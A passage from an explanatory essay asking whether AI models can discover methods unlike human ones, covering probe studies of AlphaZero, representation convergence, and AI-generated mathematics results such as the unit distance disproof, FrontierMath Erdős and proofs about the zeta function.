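For addition, the representation premise looks false. GPT-J and Pythia learned only by imitating text, in which people add in columns and carry, but they developed a method that no school teaches. Adding small numbers is a simple task, though, and nobody has traced in comparable detail how a model finds a difficult proof.

### Human chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) still found human concepts in its network. They looked for concepts such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and threats, and measured many of them using scores that the chess program Stockfish 8 calculates with formulas written by people.

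Researchers gave AlphaZero's network positions from human games and recorded the activity in each of its 20 main layers. For every concept, they fitted a probe, a formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of one layer's activity. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero to limit how much of the concept the probe could compute itself. They typically fitted a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000.

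The probes predicted many concepts well. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes on the tenth layer and later predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an R² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit. Early in training, R² was very low. Since the researchers fitted every probe in the same way, the improvement must have come from changes in the network. A second training run gave similar results.

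AlphaZero could not have taken these concepts from human games. It probably learned them because the rules of chess make king safety and threats useful to any player trying to win. AlphaGo Zero likewise rediscovered standard corner sequences in Go. Finding a human concept inside a language model is therefore weak evidence that it came from human text, unless a learner without human text would lack it. This argument is weaker for language itself, because the task involves people, as it does in Diplomacy.

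### What a probe can miss

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a network tracked only how many pieces remained, a probe could still estimate how long the game had lasted, even if the game's length had no effect on the network's moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have picked up quantities that merely correlate with the human concepts.

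An unsuccessful probe is just as ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues could not predict some concepts, many involving pawns. The network may lack those concepts, or it may spread the information over more units than a probe with few weights can capture. For others, including threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and fell sharply later. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

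In 12 outlying positions, the probe scored White much higher than Stockfish did, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished queen exchange because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network partly has to predict the result. The network's evaluation therefore closely resembled the human formula, but differed from it in these positions for an understandable reason.

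Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the network's activity, as in the experiments on addition. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with human strategic themes in AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They found a direction in the network's activity for each theme and pushed the activity slightly along it. This could improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme, and the improvement was greatest for the directions that identified their themes most reliably. At least some of the human concepts therefore affect AlphaZero's play.

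### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only the concepts they looked for, and people already had all of those. Schut and colleagues mainly aimed to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity whose value was consistently higher, or consistently lower, along the selected line than along the rejected ones. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

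Most of the candidate concepts failed one of two tests. The first was whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, they checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games described the concept better than patterns in human games did, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

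This measure of novelty is indirect because it compares how AlphaZero's network responds to the two sets of games and doesn't measure what human players know. The network's responses to the two sets were also fairly similar. In the layer the researchers used most, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them and went on to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct solutions:

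| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. But the later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may simply have learned what sort of move was expected. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

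The grandmasters' comments are more informative about what was new. In one position, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the area around Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Players have long used such provocations. The unusual part was that White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and simply continue developing, which works only because of the weakened pawns.

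Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that conflict with the usual human principles. They suggest that players learn early which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero has no such habits. Similarly, on the distributional account, a model trained on human games would start with a low probability for a quiet queen sacrifice. The grandmasters' progress suggests that people can reduce their own bias with a few examples.

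### Whether different models converge

If the problem determines how a good learner represents it, different networks should represent it in more similar ways as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, in training data or in whether they handle text or images.

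To test this, researchers give two networks the same items and compare how each arranges them internally. One measure counts shared neighbours. With 1,000 items, it might list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear in both lists. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement.

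*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. The strongest objection comes from Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), showed that larger models can score higher on similarity without being more alike. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two 30-layer networks allow 900 comparisons and two 60-layer networks allow 3,600, so the larger pair is more likely to match well by chance.

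Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours did not. Two large models may thus both place wolves next to dogs and violins next to cellos, but differ in whether they place wolves closer to violins or to bridges.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself make the trend in CKA disappear. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

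Even clear convergence wouldn't mean that models solve problems in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision. They were also more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks had a higher CKA (centered kernel alignment, a measure of similarity between networks' internal representations) than trained ones, 0.864 compared with 0.612, so much of the similarity must come from their common design. However, CKA can mislead, so I wouldn't rely much on the size of this gap.

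Convergence among language models is also poor evidence about why they resemble people. They learn from much the same human text, so they could agree because they share human habits just as easily as because they describe the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from the hypothesis, that better models should match human brain activity more closely, but a positive result would have the same two explanations. AlphaZero is a better case because it had no human games to pick up habits from.

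*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the measured agreement may reflect chance correlations. It also suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their data.

### Unusual wording and unusual methods

Reinforcement learning can change the language in which a model reasons. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not favor readable reasoning. Only the habits the model learned by imitation, and any KL penalty, limit how far its wording drifts. Such training led DeepSeek-R1-Zero to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning.

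Readers can easily mistake strange wording for strange thinking. For example, a model might add 36 and 59 by writing "6·9 > 5 c1, 3·5·c > 9", which is ordinary carrying in shorthand. Claude, by contrast, gave an ordinary explanation of a calculation that the network had done differently.

A change of language can be just as superficial. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in the middle layers whatever the language, while the active features differed much more between languages in the first and last layers. If R1-Zero is similar, it could switch from English to Chinese mid-answer without changing its method.

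Researchers could find out by rewriting the odd passages in plain English and letting the model continue from there. If its accuracy fell, the odd text may have held information that the translation lost; if it still reached the right answers, the wording probably didn't matter. This would test only the written part of the method. To learn whether reinforcement learning had changed the internal part, researchers would have to trace how the network solves the same problems before and after that training. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero at many stages of its training in this way, but none of the studies of addition did so for a language model.

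## New mathematics and science from models pretrained on human text

Most of the studies so far gave models problems whose answers people already knew. An open problem is a better test because there is no human solution to imitate. But a model that solves one may have used only techniques found in its training text. So for each case it matters whether the result was new, whether the method was new, and who checked.

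### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025, combines a language model with an automatic evaluator. The user supplies a starting program and code that runs and scores candidate programs. At each step, AlphaEvolve puts a few earlier programs into a prompt, the language model proposes changes, and the evaluator scores the result. AlphaEvolve stores good programs with their scores and uses them in later prompts.

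The language model's weights never change, so this is search rather than reinforcement learning. But the prompts change, which changes the probabilities of the model's next proposals. A program that would be a very improbable answer to the original question can be a small, ordinary edit of the five-hundredth program in the store. As with rewards for intermediate steps, the number of attempts needed depends on the probability of each improvement, not on the probability of writing the finished solution in one attempt.

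The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's scheme needs 48, which anyone can check by multiplying out the formulas. The language model improved a program that looks for such schemes by numerical optimisation, a familiar approach, and that program found the scheme.

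Critics pointed out that a method published by Abraham Waksman in 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method assumes that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods, it therefore can't be applied to blocks within a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's result was new among methods that don't make this assumption, but descriptions that left out that condition made it sound like an overall record, even though a method with fewer multiplications had existed for 55 years. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a scheme with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

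### AlphaProof

Unlike AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's AlphaProof changes its weights. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean shows what remains to be proved, a network proposes the next steps and estimates how much work is left, and a tree search explores the promising ones.

The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from the roughly 100,000 human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements to supply enough problems for the 100 million proofs that followed. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving the resulting statements. Every proof it found became training material. For the hardest problems, it also practised on variants before returning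 to the original problem.

In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. The results weren't new, because the people who set the problems already had solutions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped to mark AlphaProof's answers, was impressed that it had found a non-obvious construction. He was judging its skill, so his comment is weak evidence of whether a person would have found the construction strange.

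### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the maximum is below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and added their individual assessments.

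The proof represents points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The aim is to find many such differences, and a set of points where adding any of these differences to a point in the set usually gives another point in the set. Each point then has about as many neighbours at distance 1 as there are differences.

The differences in Erdős's grid come from prime numbers. Among the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *b*i with whole *a* and *b*, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). The ratio of these factors, (3 + 4i)/5, has absolute value 1. The prime 13 similarly gives (5 + 12i)/13. Each further prime that factors this way multiplies the number of available differences, but it also enlarges their common denominator, so the grid needs more points. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, but the number of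 differences grew too slowly relative to the number of points to disprove his conjecture.

The model instead kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system by using a sequence of number fields, which contain the roots of additional equations. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, one ordinary prime splits into *f* pairs of factors, and each pair gives a separate choice. The number of differences can then grow exponentially with *f*, as the number of points does.

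Suppose each of *n* = 10^*f* points has 1.1^*f* neighbours at distance 1. Since 1.1 is about 10^0.04, there are roughly *n*^1.04 such pairs, however large *f* becomes. The conjecture is therefore false if the number of neighbours per point grows exponentially with *f*, even slowly.

Two obstacles could cancel the gain. Some combinations of factors don't correspond to a number in the field, and the points may be spread too thinly. In many sequences of fields, these losses grow too fast. But in the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences in which the losses grow by at most a constant factor per degree, and a large enough number of differences outweighs those losses.

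Each point has *f* complex coordinates, so the points lie in a space of 2*f* dimensions. The model chose fields in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number moves a point by exactly one unit in every coordinate, so keeping only one coordinate gives points in the plane and preserves these distances. In the simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess is enough.

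### Was the method new?

Almost every component of this proof had a human precedent. Alon and colleagues trace the method for producing the differences to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and note that coding theorists had long used points from such sequences of fields. They describe letting the degree of the field grow in this problem as novel.

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that people might have missed this because the natural version of Erdős's construction in any single field gives the same bound as the original grid, so there is no sign that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but he found it intimidating, and such attempts often fail.

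The mathematicians' assessments differ mainly in emphasis. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of the original one. Arul Shankar considers the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and thinks it shows that models can have original ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the one that studied the model's proof would have found the counterexample if it had spent the same amount of time looking for one. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

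The result was new and contradicted what most experts believed. According to Shankar, most of the model's written reasoning consisted of attempts to construct a counterexample, although its training text presumably favoured the conjecture. The human consensus therefore did not confine the model to attempting a proof. The method seems to combine known ideas in a new way, with one step that people had considered too unpromising to pursue.

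In his contribution, Gowers proposes a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert needs *k* bits of hints and then time *t* to complete the proof. An expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities, so the difficulty is about 2^*k* + *t*. Ten bits give about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits give about a trillion. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length in bits, because an expert would be slow to try it.

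This closely resembles the distributional account, with the expert's expectations in place of a model's prior. Gowers guesses that the disproof needed only a short series of hints, and that a human proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem would have needed a longer one. He also expects any remaining human advantage to be in efficiency, not in doing things that models cannot do at all. He calls his estimates wild speculation, and nobody has computed the measure for either proof.

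An earlier Erdős problem may be a better example of an unfamiliar approach. Physics World reports that people had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. A language model took a different route, which led to a proof of less than a page. But only the route's application to this problem was new, and people can easily absorb a proof that short.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

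Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test where the number of failures is known. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered important and difficult. A model has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

The research institute then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000 for all attempts, including the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also compared the repeated solutions:

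| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Apparently distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: how tightly whole numbers can be packed if all their subset sums differ | disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74: colouring infinite graphs that are almost bipartite | disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126: how many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548: which graphs must contain every tree of a given size | proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
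| 571: possible growth rates for graphs that avoid a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The counts of distinct arguments come from a superficial first look, but they suggest that the model could approach some of these problems in more than one way. That would be surprising if it were repeating a single memorised solution.

In Conjecture 548, Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962 that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture has a proof that Bloom calls surprisingly short and elegant.

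For each ordering of the graph's *n* points, the proof counts the points linked to the first one. If the graph has *m* links, the total over all orderings is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each link can be used in two directions and the linked point can occupy any later position. An inductive argument shows that this total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if the graph does not contain some tree with *k* points. Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a graph with more links than this must contain the tree.

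Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique in combinatorics. The hard part was deciding what to count and how to make the induction work, which people had failed to do for more than 60 years. The proof is therefore a new result by a recognisably human method. Conjecture 571 may be different, since Bloom considers its proof the hardest of the five and expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take some time.

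By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The October manuscripts and the zeta function

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model produced most of them with one fixed procedure, using about as much computation for each as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

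Only some of the results were formally checked. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 were formalized, and that researchers found nonsensical explanations in some manuscripts and results that others had already obtained. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse the findings. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) counted three withdrawals, all of results without Lean proofs.

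The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a region near real part 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. One of OpenAI's manuscripts excludes all zeros with real part above 7/8, and another gives the weaker bound 11/12. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who proved this would immediately earn a Fields Medal.

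Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through this proof. Alexander Dunn, one of the reviewers, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) notes that techniques he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed contributed to it. The result was new and astonished specialists, but its method again drew partly on recent human work. The result also departed from OpenAI's fixed procedure, and people edited the 11/12 manuscript for readability.

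On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof establishes the right statement without extra assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

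It is still unknown whether the method is new. In March, before this proof existed, Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge says that he directed the search towards certain avenues and doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

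A formal proof can be enormous even when people already understand its ideas, so the Riemann proof's 17 million lines are poor evidence that its method is alien to people. The original unit distance disproof filled 18 pages, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. At that ratio, 17 million lines would correspond to about 255 pages, though the ratio could be quite different for the Riemann proof.

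### Earlier human work behind a claim of novelty

A model's seemingly new result may already be in the published literature, where a thorough search can find it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

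A human contribution can also enter through the prompt. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude had part of the discovery in its prompt when it made its contribution, and inspecting its training data would not reveal this. One would have to compare what the researchers told Claude with what it added. The enzyme system could still be new to science, but its novelty would be weak evidence of what the model could discover from its training alone.

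The origins of ideas can also remain in dispute. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports. A proof checker can't settle such a dispute because it checks only whether an argument is valid.

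### Why models give such similar answers

These discoveries seem hard to reconcile with the finding that language models repeat themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 requests that have no single correct answer. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, even though different companies had built the models.

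This is good evidence that models strongly favour a few answers, and it counts against the idea that sampling more often will by itself produce variety. It is weaker evidence that human text causes the narrowness. People have written far more than two metaphors for time, so a model that reproduced the full variety of human text would give more varied answers. Later training can reduce that variety. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human preferences made a model's answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did.

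The two kinds of evidence also measure different parts of a model's output distribution. Jiang and colleagues examined what models usually say when no checker rewards an unusual answer. A search for a proof can discard thousands of failures and keep one rare success. A model could therefore give the river metaphor almost every time and still occasionally find an unexpected proof. The same model might have much more trouble producing an original poem, because no automatic check would recognise one.

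### Selection and undisclosed training

Published successes don't show how often models fail. Adamczewski and Bloom note, following a lecture by Tao, that companies announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems partly fills this gap for its October release. Anthropic also published a record of the attempts behind an August result on the zeta function. It lists two runs that contributed core ideas and 30 attempts at progress on the Riemann hypothesis that were refuted, abandoned or unused. Some of those 30 never ran.

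Failure rates show how many attempts a discovery took, but not how unusual it was for the model. Judging that requires knowing what the model learned from, and developers of the leading models don't disclose their training data. Choosing open problems ensures only that no complete solution was available. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a solution can fall anywhere between copying a known proof and recombining known techniques in ways that amount to real research, and that experts may need a long time to decide where it falls.

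The amount of reinforcement learning is also unclear. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would total 53 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain its starting model. By contrast, xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". OpenAI has not given a comparable figure for the model behind the October manuscripts.

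Some of these systems may therefore no longer count as trained mainly on human solutions, depending on how the training data is measured. AlphaProof generated about a thousand formal proofs for every human one it started from, so by number of proofs it trained mostly on its own work. The strong claim is supposed to hold whatever further training a model gets, so a model that goes beyond human-like solutions after enough reinforcement learning contradicts it, even though a defender of the claim could try to exclude AlphaProof for having trained mostly on its own proofs.

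The developers could provide much better evidence by testing earlier versions of their models. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI could give the same prompt to versions of the model from before reinforcement learning and from later stages of training, and count how often each tries fields of growing degree. This would show whether the decisive idea was already fairly common after pretraining, became common through reward, or remained rare until a long search happened to find it.
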